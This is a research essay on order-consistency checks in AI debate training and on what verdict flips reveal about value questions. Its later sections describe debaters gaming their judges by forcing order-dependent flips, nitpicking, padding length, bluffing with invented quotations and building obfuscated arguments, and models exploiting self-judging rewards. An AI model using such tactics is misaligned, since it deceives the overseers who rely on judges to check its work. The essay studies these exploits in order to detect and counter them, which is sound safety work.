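Models are also decisive when they choose without a debate. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models matched people's answers well on dilemmas with a broad consensus. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the share of GPT-based models' answers favouring a given judgment differed from the human share by about 0.34. If a model is that far from an even split, it gives the same answer 84% of the time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. They seldom expressed indecision, even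 when the prompt let them flip a coin, and did so significantly less often than people.

The claim that the rule drops contested questions is still partly true. MoralChoice, a benchmark of moral decisions, contains both clear and ambiguous scenarios. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options before training their small model, its answer flipped in 14.3% of 680 ambiguous cases and 1.2% of 587 clear ones. Ambiguous cases accounted for about 93% of the flips.

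But about 86% of the ambiguous cases did not flip. If a dataset had equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous cases, dropping flips would lower the ambiguous share only from 50% to 46%. The model acknowledged the ambiguity instead of choosing a side in 16.0% of cases, and some of the stable answers may have been of this type. This test also had no advocates, and verdicts can flip much more often when both sides have one, as they did in the split legal appeals that Suttle and Lillis used.

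### What a flip may mean

Developers working with human labels can sometimes tell a mistake from a disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removed labels that contradicted the preference they were meant to record, but kept cases where two annotators rated the same answers differently, treating these as genuine ambiguity. A flip looks like a contradiction, because one judge has preferred both A to B and B to A. But on a value question, a flip could have at least four explanations, and they support different training signals.

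| Explanation of the flip | Signal it would justify |
|---|---|
| The sides are nearly equal | A label of ½, or the mean of the verdicts |
| The options cannot be ranked | No preference between the sides, but perhaps a reward for an answer that explains the conflict |
| The judge failed to follow the arguments | No label from this judge |
| The judgment depends on the path taken to it | The mean over paths, or a verdict that survives further debate |

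If the considerations for and against the car ban are almost balanced, a label of ½ records that they are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that even a well-calibrated judge often changes its verdict on close pairs when the order is swapped.

**Options that cannot be ranked.** Some philosophers hold that two options can be unequal even though neither is better. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Suppose someone judges neither career better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Many people find that the raise would not settle the matter, which suggests that the careers were not equal.

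Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can still be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. John Broome argues instead that it is vague which option is better.

Calmer streets for some residents and shorter journeys for others may be a case where neither outcome is better but the two aren't equal. A tie label would then be wrong. Most preference training gives each answer a single score, so if two answers have equal scores, a slightly better version of one must beat both. A tie threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model, can let answer B tie with both answer A and an improved version of A, but not with a second improvement as well. If each version of A beats the last by more than the threshold, the first and third differ by more than twice the threshold, so B's score can't be within the threshold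 of both.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, reach a related conclusion with a formal model of a person who has several priorities. When a comparison forces a choice, conflict between strongly held priorities can distort that person's answers. Some priorities, such as proportionality, depend on what happens in other cases. Whether the car ban is fair to people at the edge of town may depend on what else the city does for them, and a verdict on the ban alone can't reflect that.

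If the options can't be ranked, the drop rule is right not to record a preference. But it removes such a debate only if the verdict flips when the order is swapped, and models sometimes invent a ranking. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of stated preferences and asked them to compare items that those preferences left unranked. In free-form answers, GPT-5.2 reliably acknowledged that the items were incomparable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did when given 150 preferences. Some failures came from counting how many others each item beat. A verdict based on such a count doesn't depend on which item comes first, so the drop rule would keep it.

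A judge may also change its verdict when the order is swapped because it can't keep track of the debate. The clearest evidence comes from questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues (2026) had weaker models judge the same debates with the correct side first and with it second. Under one set of instructions, Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before reading the arguments. Its accuracy rose to 94.8% when the correct side came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second, so its verdict must have changed in at least 65% of the debates.

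A tie label would be a mistake here because it would record the judge's confusion as a fact about the question. It is better to discard the verdict and find a better judge. A developer can estimate how often the judge is confused by first testing it on factual debates. Comparing judges of different sizes can also help. In the study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the smaller judge flipped on 22.7% of the argument pairs that people rated furthest apart, and the larger judge flipped on only 2.6%. On a value question, however, a larger judge may be steadier either because it understands the arguments better or because it leans more strongly toward one answer.

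Even a judge that follows every argument may reach a conclusion that depends on which side it read first. If it reads A first, it may take safety as the standard and treat B's points as drawbacks to manage. If it reads B first, it may start by asking who bears the burden. The judge's two explanations in the car-ban example fit this pattern, although a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict.

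Human moral judgments also depend on the order in which scenarios are presented, and expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral scenarios in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, or by pushing someone into its path. Order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

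In a 2015 follow-up, the same researchers found that order effects were no smaller among participants who reported expertise or a stable prior opinion on the issue. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects either.

These experiments changed the order of separate cases, not of two arguments about one case, and participants could remember the first case when they judged the next. The experiments therefore show that even experts' moral views can depend on order, but they don't measure how often a debate verdict would flip. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is still unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people.

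People can also change their ratings when they see the same text again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched a dataset of chatbot ratings for cases where one person scored the same response twice, at least 15 points apart. It found 44, with gaps of up to 90 points. The search looked only for large gaps, so it doesn't show how common they are, and many things besides order could have caused them.

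If a verdict depends on the order of the debate, a developer could train on each verdict together with the order that produced it, but this might teach the model to adopt whichever frame it sees first. Averaging the verdicts from both orders makes sense if there is no reason to prefer either order. The developer could also let the debate continue, since the opening speaker's influence had mostly faded by the closing remarks in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*.

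### An experiment that rewarded moral arguments

The training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows how a model can become more consistent without improving its moral judgment. A large model extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and wrote the conflicting duties as logical statements. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. It did not determine which duty should prevail. The 156 dilemmas that passed this check formed the training set.

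The team paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, which made 780 prompts. The small model, Gemma 4 4B, judged its own arguments, so the judge also changed during training. It judged them in both orders, and a verdict that flipped when the order changed counted as a tie.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that flipped, ambiguous moral choices | 14.3% | 6.6% |
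| Answers that flipped, clear moral choices | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Matched a fable to its moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Left pairs of human-written arguments unresolved | 33.5% | 47.3% |

Flips on ambiguous choices fell because about 52 more of the 680 cases became stable than became unstable. Nothing suggests that the new answers were better. The model scored its own replies for whether they accepted the user's framing, but a larger judge that training did not change also found that more of them did, with the rate rising from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two judges applied very different thresholds, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

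The model's tone also became more decisive. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often, and the share of indirect replies to everyday requests for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Scoring order-dependent verdicts as ties did not prevent this, perhaps because the judge preferred that style.

Putting four randomly chosen example answers in the prompt also made the model more consistent without training, and it flipped on only 4.3% of ambiguous choices. But it then labeled 103 of the 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5. On the advice test, random examples made it accept the user's framing in 81.4% of posts. A low flip rate is therefore poor evidence of sound moral judgment.

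The model became a less consistent judge after training. Most of the rise in unresolved pairs came from flips, but declared ties also increased from 3.6% to 8.8%. On pairs that it resolved both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before. Training rewarded the model for writing arguments, not for judging them, and the gain in consistency did not carry over to judging.

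If a developer's judge drifted in the same way, the drop rule would keep 52.7% of pairs instead of 66.5%, and the mix of questions in the training data could change even if the developer added no new questions. The team measured the drift on human-written arguments, so it may have been different on the model's own arguments.

The experiment tested neither the drop rule nor two-sided debate, and no run used a fixed judge. Each set-up ran only once. However, two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same gain in consistency without improving moral judgment, so the general pattern is less likely to be an accident of a single run.

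### Judging on behalf of a described person

Telling the judge whose values to apply can help it decide a value question, though it may not settle the question. For example, deciding the car ban on behalf of a night worker at the edge of town gives the judge some guidance on how to weigh longer journeys against quieter streets.

Even so, the verdict may depend on order. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a description of a person, a request for advice and four answers to rank. Typical requests were about which phone to buy or how to balance work and personal life. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 42 of 96 cases. Ranking at random would change it in about 72. The team did not rerun the rankings with the answers in the same order, so some of the 42 changes may reflect variation between runs.

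Many of the changes plausibly happened because the answers were nearly equal in quality. All four answers came from versions of the same small model that differed only in their training labels. In the 20 cases with more than one human rater, the raters agreed on only 48% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

In a separate test with two answers instead of four, DeepSeek picked the same answer in both orders on 89.6% of 192 pairs. The team repeated 48 of these pairs in the same order, and DeepSeek was consistent on 95.8% of them, compared with 87.5% when the order changed. That difference is too uncertain to show that order affected its choices. The two-answer and four-answer tests also used different material, so the number of answers may not be the only reason their results differ.

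*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) used the drop rule when comparing personalised models, excluding ties and any verdict that changed with order from its win rates. The order-dependent verdicts alone made up 16.5% to 36.3% of the evaluated inputs. Repeating the judgments gave similar results, but paraphrasing the descriptions of people's values removed one of six preference reversals the study had reported. A verdict can therefore survive a change of order and still depend on the wording of those descriptions.

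### The model still has to answer

If a developer trained a model on a single verdict about the car ban, the model might learn an answer that depended on which speech the judge read first. Many debates on the same question, in random orders, would partly cancel this error, but a training set may contain only one debate on it. The model could then give the same arbitrary answer to everyone who asked. Discarding verdicts that change when the speeches are swapped avoids this. It also avoids labelling the two sides as equal when they may be impossible to rank.

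But someone may still ask the trained model about the car ban, and its answer will have to come from what it learnt elsewhere. Suppose the judge consistently favoured safety in debates about speed limits near schools. The model may learn that safety outweighs travel time and apply this to the ban, giving a firm answer that no verdict on the ban supported. The translation models that Chen and colleagues trained only on clear pairs made a similar error by giving strong preferences on nearly tied pairs.

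Some of the remaining debates may divide people as much as the car ban does, even though the judge has a firm opinion on them. Generalising from these debates would extend the judge's firm opinions to questions it had doubts about. Labelling the car ban debate a tie would work against this on that question, but the label would be wrong if the judge had misread the speeches.

The size of this effect is unknown. No one appears to have trained debaters under the drop rule and then tested them on the value questions it removed.

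## How debaters may adapt to the rule

The earlier calculations of which verdicts to count assumed fixed speeches, but during training the speeches change in response to the rule. A debater with the weaker case may find it easier to make the verdict depend on order than to win the argument, and training will reinforce that if it increases the debater's reward. A flip is *forced* if it happens because of how one side wrote its speech, not because the question is close.

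### What a flip is worth to the losing side

Suppose B has the weaker case in the car-ban debate. Over many attempts at its speech, B wins in both orders 10% of the time, loses in both 70% of the time, and gets a verdict that flips with the order 20% of the time. A double win scores +1, a flip, if kept, scores 0, and a double loss scores −1, except under the both-orders reward, which is always 1 or 0. The table compares the reward for each outcome with B's average reward, which is the baseline for training. The numbers are invented, and the results are calculated from them rather than observed in experiments.

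| Rule | B's average | Wins both | Flip | Loses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie or averaging rule | −0.6 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Drop rule | −0.75 | +1.75 | no update | −0.25 |
| Both-orders reward | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Under the tie rule, a flip scores 0.6 above B's usual result, so training makes the speech that caused it more likely. Averaging has the same effect when the judge only names a winner. Under the drop rule, a speech that causes a flip gets no update, while a losing speech becomes less likely. Speeches that cause flips therefore still become more common relative to losing ones, but more slowly than under the tie rule.

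The both-orders reward gives B the same score for a flip as for a loss, so B has no reason to prefer either. A, however, scores less for a flip than for a win. If B's speeches changed so that 20 of its 70 losses became flips, B's average would stay at 0.1 while A's fell from 0.7 to 0.5. A therefore has a reason to write speeches that win from either position, but nothing discourages B from making the debate harder to judge.

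Under the tie rule, a debater's incentive depends on whether it is ahead. For A, whose average is +0.6, a flip is 0.6 worse than usual. When one model plays both sides, the rule trains it to cause flips when it is behind and avoid them when it is ahead. If the sides are evenly matched, a flip scores the same as the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The pressure to force flips is strongest on lopsided questions, where a flip is most misleading. A developer who sees a flip on a value question may conclude that the considerations are balanced, when the losing side has only made them look that way.

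Something similar has happened with repeated votes in a single order. In training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was the share of eight votes it won. Late in training, the critic often complained about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. These complaints rarely won a majority, but they occasionally won some of the votes and so earned a partial reward. If the reward had depended on the majority verdict, they would usually have earned nothing.

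Some training outside debate already averages over both orders. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a judge compares each pair of a model's answers in both orders, and each answer's reward is its average score. A weaker answer that wins in one order therefore earns more than one that loses in both. However, the answers don't respond to each other, so the model has fewer ways than a debater to interfere with how the judge reads the competing answer.

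### How a speech could make order matter

In a sound page-swap test, the debater writes its speech before the order is set, so it can't tailor the speech to first or second place. To make the verdict change with the order, it would need a single speech that leaves the judge relying on position.

A debater could make the verdict flip when the order is swapped by resembling the opponent. B could argue that the city should restrict cars but give permits to night workers, which is close to what A might propose. If the judge can't tell the two proposals apart, the order they appear in may decide the verdict, as it often does when two answers are close. Carro and colleagues anticipated this convergence in their 2026 experiment, though not as a way to force flips. They worried that debaters trained to be truthful would express the same position in different words, so they required each debater to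 keep to an assigned general stance.

Ambiguous speeches could also make the verdict depend on the order. If B says that the plan must be "fair to everyone who travels", a judge that has just read A's speech may take this as a point about pedestrians, while a judge that reads B first may think of commuters. A debater could also tell the judge how to use the order, for example by claiming that whoever speaks first must meet the burden of proof. Developers could look for such explicit claims, but vague or imitative speeches would be harder to catch.

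Any of these tactics might also make the judge see a smaller lead for the other side, which would help the debater under every rule. Suppose the judge has no order offset and B's content margin rises from −2 to −0.5 because its speech has blurred the issue. B's average score rises from 0.12 to 0.38, with a win counting as 1, and its share of the kept debates rises from 2% to 27%. Its chance of winning in both orders rises from 1% to 14%. The choice of rule therefore can't remove the reward for confusing the judge, but it can change how much a debater gains when the confusion makes order matter more.

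Debaters may never learn such tactics in training if they don't already produce them occasionally by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model would exploit. In one check, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer written without the usual box around it. A model primed to produce unboxed answers began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A model without that priming produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the judge.

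Flips are common with many judges, even without priming by debaters. But training can reinforce flipping only if some speeches cause more flips than others. A developer can check this before training by sampling many speeches for one side, judging each in both orders against the same opposing speech, and testing whether their flip rates differ by more than chance.

Models learn shortcuts based on position when it predicts reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on mathematics questions where choosing option A was rewarded. Several then chose A more often on unrelated questions about subjects such as biology and management. Those models picked the option themselves, which is easier than steering a judge, so the result shows only that models readily learn to use position when they can.

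### What the rule does discourage

Developers want a consistency check to remove the reward for tricks that work in only one position. In the simple model, it reduces that reward but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose B's speech has log-odds of −2 in either position, which gives it a 12% chance of winning. A striking opening line adds 2 to its log-odds when the judge reads the speech first and nothing when the judge reads it second.

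| How the verdicts are scored | B's expected reward without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, B always first | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Averaging rule | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Both-orders reward | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The line gains B 0.38 when B always speaks first, half as much under averaging, and about an eighth as much under the both-orders reward. Under the drop rule, B's share of the kept debates rises from 2% to 12%, and its chance of a recorded loss falls from 78% to 44%. Of these rules, the both-orders reward best discourages using a one-position trick in a weak speech, but it does little to discourage the same trick in a strong one. If B's log-odds started at +2, the line would gain B 0.10 with a single verdict and 0.09 under the both-orders reward.

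### Exploits that work in either order

A trick that fools the judge in both positions passes the order-consistency check. Most known cases of judge exploitation in debate training either involve such tricks or come from formats where the debaters' order can't be swapped.

In one set of 2026 training runs on competition mathematics, a proposer wrote a solution, a critic reviewed it, the proposer replied, and the critic replied last. The critic learnt to say first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. It used harsh language and called correct solutions incomplete. A weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

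A consistency check could not have caught this, because the critic always spoke last and the judge saw only one order. If both sides wrote their final statements at the same time, the judge could read them in either order, and any advantage from being last on the page would show up as flipped verdicts. But a debater could still save its attack for the final round, where it would go unanswered in both orders, and the harsh tone would remain as well.

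Debaters can also exploit length. Kenton and colleagues first trained a critic without a word limit, and it won through length. Swapping the speeches on the page would not have stopped it, because a long speech is just as long in either position. If one side in a symmetric debate used length to win 95% of verdicts, and the two verdicts were independent, only 9.5% of debates would flip. Nearly all the kept labels would favour the longer speech, so the data would look unusually clean.

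The team fixed this with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding it. At 150 words the critic used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, although the accuracy of the solutions stayed stable. A tight limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the other side had misread the problem. Instructions to the debater didn't prevent exploitation. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training under the adversarial reward produced the same nitpicking as a prompt to attack. A developer who tells debaters not to confuse the judge should expect the reward to override the instruction in the same way.

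Comparing a speech only with others from the same group can also miss growth in length. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues penalised arguments longer than their group's average. This removed the advantage of length within each group, but the average argument still grew from 780 words to 1,078 because the penalty did not address growth shared by all eight arguments in a group. They attribute the growth to the style of argument that the judge rewarded, not to deliberate exploitation of length.

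The clearest evidence that optimisation exploits judging errors unrelated to order comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in which Zhou (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics using their own verdicts as the reward. The judge saw one answer at a time, so order could not affect its verdict, and it had no reference solution. For a small model told to answer without reasoning, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges the model had not trained against. A larger judge from the same family accepted 57% of wrong answers before training and 77% after.

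Zhou then tried a stricter reward that required three judges from different companies to accept the answer. As the model trained, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that played no part in the reward also accepted more of them. The both-orders reward has the same structure, but it uses two readings by one judge instead of three judges. It should therefore push debaters towards whatever persuades the judge in both readings, including arguments that exploit errors the judge makes both times.

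In this case, making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was shown cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. This remedy doesn't carry over easily to the car ban, because the judge has no correct answer to compare the speeches with. If it commits to a view before reading them, it might just reward whichever side agrees with it.

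These models had no opponent to point out their errors, and Zhou treats debate as a separate safeguard. Some evidence suggests that an opponent helps. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and selecting those that a weak judge preferred. On coding problems, this selection raised the win rate but lowered accuracy when the judge had no critic to help it. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, though selecting stronger critiques made little further difference. The experiments used only 28 questions, all with checkable answers. They suggest that the opposing debater, rather than the consistency check, has to catch most tricks that work in either order.

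### Obfuscated arguments and undecided debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) described a version of the forced draw before anyone proposed a consistency rule, in debates whose outcome stays uncertain until the end. In one example, every new argument is so persuasive that the judge sides with whoever spoke last. In another, a dishonest debater stalls by raising an unlikely problem that the opponent must spend a turn answering. When the judge runs out of patience, it decides based on a surface impression.

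Barnes and Christiano report a harder problem in *Debate update*, from debates in which people played both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. The debater picks a claim that sounds relevant, would help its case, and has about an even chance of being false if the debater's answer is wrong. It supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. The argument is then likely to rest on several false claims, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of error. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart.

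If nothing in the content separates the two cases, the order of the speeches might decide the verdict. A debater could then use an *obfuscated argument*, one whose flaw the opponent can't find, to make the verdict flip when the order is swapped, though no one seems to have tested this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a related point about rewards. In classic debate, a debater loses if it can't find a flaw in the other's argument, so an obfuscated argument lets a dishonest debater "force a draw".

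Allowing draws can still make sense. In a 2023 research update, Anthropic planned for debates to end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, so that an obfuscated argument would not push the judge into a false verdict. The update's training runs didn't try this. Their judge chose between two answers, and each debater's reward was the gap between the judge's scores for them. An undecided result protects the judge from a false verdict, but if training scores it as a draw, the losing side can aim for one. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic. Their paper gives few details, so the cause may be unrelated to debaters seeking draws.

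Later theory changes what the debaters are rewarded for. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out *prover–estimator debate*, in which one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other gives each claim a probability, without having to find the false one. The reward is meant to make an argument with a hidden flaw lose instead of draw. Because the two debaters have different roles, this protocol has no page swap. It also needs smaller claims that are true or false, and a dispute about how much quiet streets are worth may not break down into such claims.

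### Telling forced flips from close debates

No published experiment appears to have tested whether debaters learn to force flips under a consistency rule. The closest is the run by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, which scored flips as ties but had no opposing sides. A developer could run a first test without any training by following the method of Arcadia Alignment. They would sample 50 speeches for each side of a question, judge all 2,500 pairings in both orders, and select the speeches that score best under each rule. If the weaker side's speeches selected under the tie rule led to flipped verdicts more often than those selected under the both-orders reward, that would be evidence that the tie rule creates an incentive to force flips.

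A rising flip rate during training is the obvious warning sign, but it can also have a harmless cause. As two copies of a model improve, their speeches may become more evenly matched, and close debates flip more often. The simple model shows how to tell the two cases apart. In the table below, the flip rate about doubles both in the harmless case, where the margin shrinks, and in the worrying one, where the order offset grows.

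| | At the start | Sides become closer | Judge relies more on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content margin q | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Order offset b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Flip rate | 23% | 51% | 50% |
| Kept debates won by the stronger side | 98% | 69% | 98% |
| Flips that favour the first position | 73% | 73% | 98% |

If the sides have become closer, the stronger side wins fewer of the kept debates. If the judge has come to rely more on order, the stronger side still wins nearly all of them, but the flipped verdicts favor one speaking position more often. These figures assume independent verdicts and an equal offset for both sides. They also can't distinguish a debater that narrows the margin by confusing the judge from one that has honestly improved, so someone would have to read the speeches to tell.

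A flip involves both sides, so a raw count can't show which debater caused it. Training that samples several versions of one speech against a fixed opponent can help identify the cause. If flips vary widely between versions of B's speech but little between versions of A's, B's writing is the more likely cause. Pairing speeches from the current model with speeches from an earlier checkpoint can show when the change began.

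Flip rates for individual questions are useful too, especially for questions that used to get consistent verdicts. A developer could mix in factual questions and clear-cut moral cases, exclude them from the reward, and watch whether their verdicts begin to flip. Because these questions aren't close calls, closeness can't explain a rise in their flip rate. They may best show whether debaters are forcing flips on other questions, provided the debaters use the same tactics on all of them.

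The developer should keep the judge fixed while measuring this, because a judge that trains along with the debaters can become less consistent on its own. Judging every debate twice may be unnecessary for monitoring alone. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on four judges' internal activations. For each judge, the classifier predicted from one reading whether swapping the order would change the verdict, and it was more accurate than features such as the judge's first choice.

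A falling flip rate may mean that the debaters have learnt to argue more clearly, or that one side has found something, such as length, that wins in either order.

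## Ways to use flips without discarding them

When the verdicts from a debate's two orders disagree, a developer can often estimate the effect of order and subtract it instead of discarding the debate. Which method works depends on what the judge returns, whether reference labels exist, and whether the speeches can swap positions in the transcript.

### Averaging the log-odds

Some judges return a probability for each side as well as a winner. In the model with a content margin q and an order offset b, side A's log-odds are q + b when the judge reads it first and q − b when the judge reads it second. Their mean is

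½[(q + b) + (q − b)] = q,

so the offset cancels and every debate stays in the data. In the car-ban debate, A's log-odds of 1.1 and −0.5 average to 0.3, its content margin. With q = 0.4 and b = 2, the mean converts back to a probability of 0.599, the figure for a judge with no offset. Averaging the two probabilities gave 0.542.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used this split to diagnose a small evaluator that reads a language model's internal states and predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The evaluator's score is positive when it favours the first reply. The content part is half the difference between the scores in the two orders, and the order part is half their sum. On 8,552 test pairs, the evaluator picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. The content part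 alone was right in 64.7% of pairs, compared with 57.1% for a single reading in random order.

The drop rule would have kept only about 24% of the pairs, because the evaluator favoured the first reply in both orders on the other 75.8%. About 79% of the order-consistent verdicts were right. On the flipped pairs, the content part was right about 60% of the time. The 24%, 79% and 60% figures follow from the published rates.

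A developer who wants only clear cases can keep the debates whose estimated margin exceeds a chosen threshold. If the judge has no randomness, discarding flips applies the same filter, but the size of the judge's bias sets the threshold.

The offset needs regular measurement because it can change during training. Across five training checkpoints of Kirin's evaluator, it rose from 0.53 to 1.26 and then fell to about zero, while the accuracy of the content part stayed between 63.7% and 65.3%. An earlier version of the paper missed the bias because it tested whether the scores in the two orders moved in opposite directions. They did, with a correlation of −0.94, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

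Log-odds averaging also needs usable probabilities. A judge that reasons in writing has usually settled on a winner before it states the verdict, so the probability of the final word is near 0 or 1 even when the debate was close. The developer can instead sample several verdicts in each order, but small samples give crude log-odds, and a unanimous vote makes them infinite. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side, which gives log-odds of 2.8 for eight votes out of eight and 1.6 for seven. The cheap judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested may suit the method better because they return a probability directly.

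Averaging doesn't remove the error that arises when coming first helps one side more than the other, or any mistake the judge makes in both orders.

### Estimating the order effect from plain verdicts

When a judge only names a winner, the developer can add an order term, b, to the Bradley–Terry formula. Side A then wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B + b) when it comes first and σ(r_A − r_B − b) when it comes second. Training fits b together with the scores r_A and r_B, and the developer leaves b out when using the scores. Statisticians add such a term for taste tests, where one sample comes first, and for sport, where one team plays at home.

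The order term, b, changes how much each verdict counts. Suppose b is 0.8 and two speeches have equal current scores. The formula gives the first speech a 69% chance of winning, so a verdict for it gets a weight of 0.31. A verdict for the second speech gets 0.69 because that speech won from the weaker position. If the order is random, one reading per debate is enough, whereas a consistency check needs two.

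Judges that can declare a tie need one more term. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 and Davidson's of 1970, which Chen and colleagues used for tied translations, treat ties as an outcome with its own probability. Davidson and Beaver added order effects in 1977. When A comes first, a win for A, a tie and a win for B then have probabilities in the ratio

e^(q + b) : 2νe^((q + b)/2) : 1,

where ν again sets how common ties are. When A comes second, −b replaces b. The Rao–Kupper version puts the same q + b into its threshold formula, so A wins with probability σ(q + b − α).

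A small medical trial shows why the ties matter. *Paired comparisons with ties* (Linacre, 1995) reanalysed comparisons of four anaesthetic creams, two of them placebos. When patients compared the best cream with its own placebo, seven preferred the active cream, seven had no preference and none preferred the placebo. Discarding the ties would leave a 7–0 win and hide the fact that half the patients could not detect the advantage. Order hardly mattered, since 38 patients in the whole trial preferred the first cream they tried and 38 preferred the second.

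Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, fitted a model of this family to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. Between two players of average strength, White, who moves first, won about 1.2 games for every one Black won, an order offset of 0.18. With no advantage for White, two such players would draw 24% of their games. The model fitted much better when both the tie rate and White's advantage could grow with the players' strength. For one pair of stronger players, the paper gives a draw rate of 49%, but its formula and estimates give 28%.

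Debate judges probably need similar flexibility, since the position a judge favours can change with the material, as Brocai and Becker found.

Giving every debate its own free margin would also be a mistake. With two verdicts per debate, the best fit assigns an infinite margin to each order-consistent debate and a margin of zero to each flipped one, which doubles the estimate of the offset b. For the largest PaLM 2 model, the estimate would be 2.8 instead of the 1.4 that the direction of its flips implies.

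The margins must come from repeated readings or from something that many debates share, such as a reward model that takes the speeches as input. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) states the general condition that a chain of comparisons must connect all the items. Two speeches about the car ban are never compared with a speech about anything else, so their verdicts alone give little information about the margin between them. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) adds a penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when one item wins every comparison.

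Fitting all the verdicts also shows how much the flips help in estimating the margin. In statistics, the information in data is a measure of how precisely the data can estimate an unknown number. With b known to be 2 and independent verdicts, the order-consistent verdicts contain 88% of the information about the margin when q = 0.4, but only 13% when q = 2. In a lopsided debate, nearly all the order-consistent verdicts favor the same side, so the frequency of flips is the best guide to how far ahead that side is. Dropping flips therefore loses most of the information about the size of large leads, even though it removes a larger share of close debates than of lopsided ones.

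These methods don't help with a proposer–critic debate, because no fitted model can separate the effect of the critic's position from the effect of its role.

### Repairing a filtered dataset

A developer who prefers to train on order-consistent labels can still correct for the selection. Under the simple model, this means adjusting both the mix of debates and the size of the margins.

Suppose there are 100 close debates (q = 0.4) and 100 lopsided ones (q = 2), and the judge has an offset of 2. The drop rule keeps about 22 of the close debates and 50 of the lopsided ones. Weighting each kept debate by the inverse of its group's retention rate (1/0.223 ≈ 4.5 for close debates, 1/0.5 = 2 for lopsided ones) makes each group count as 100 again. The weights don't recover the lost data, and because they are unequal, the 72 kept debates give about the precision of 62 equally weighted ones.

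The second adjustment halves the log-odds. Side A wins 69% of the kept close debates, which gives log-odds of 0.8. Half of that is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 59.9%. DPO multiplies the gap between two texts' scores by a constant before applying the logistic function, so doubling that constant in the training loss has the same effect. Halving is right only if the two verdicts are independent. If the judge's second reading always repeated its first, side A would already win 59.9% of the kept debates, and halving the log-odds would wrongly reduce that to 55.0%.

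Retention is hard to estimate for a single debate. Every debate in the filtered data has passed the check once, and one pass isn't enough to estimate how likely it was to pass. The developer has to collect repeated verdicts in each order, including for some of the dropped debates. Even with eight readings per order, an estimate of 0.223 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the weight could easily come out as 3 or 10 instead of 4.5. A developer with that many verdicts could also estimate the margin directly. Weighting makes more sense when a model trained on a re-judged sample predicts retention for the rest.

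A coarser version weights the kept debates by topic and needs no extra verdicts. If the rule kept 80% of debates about transport and 40% of debates about medical ethics, weights of 1.25 and 2.5 would restore the balance between the topics. Close debates within each topic would still be under-represented.

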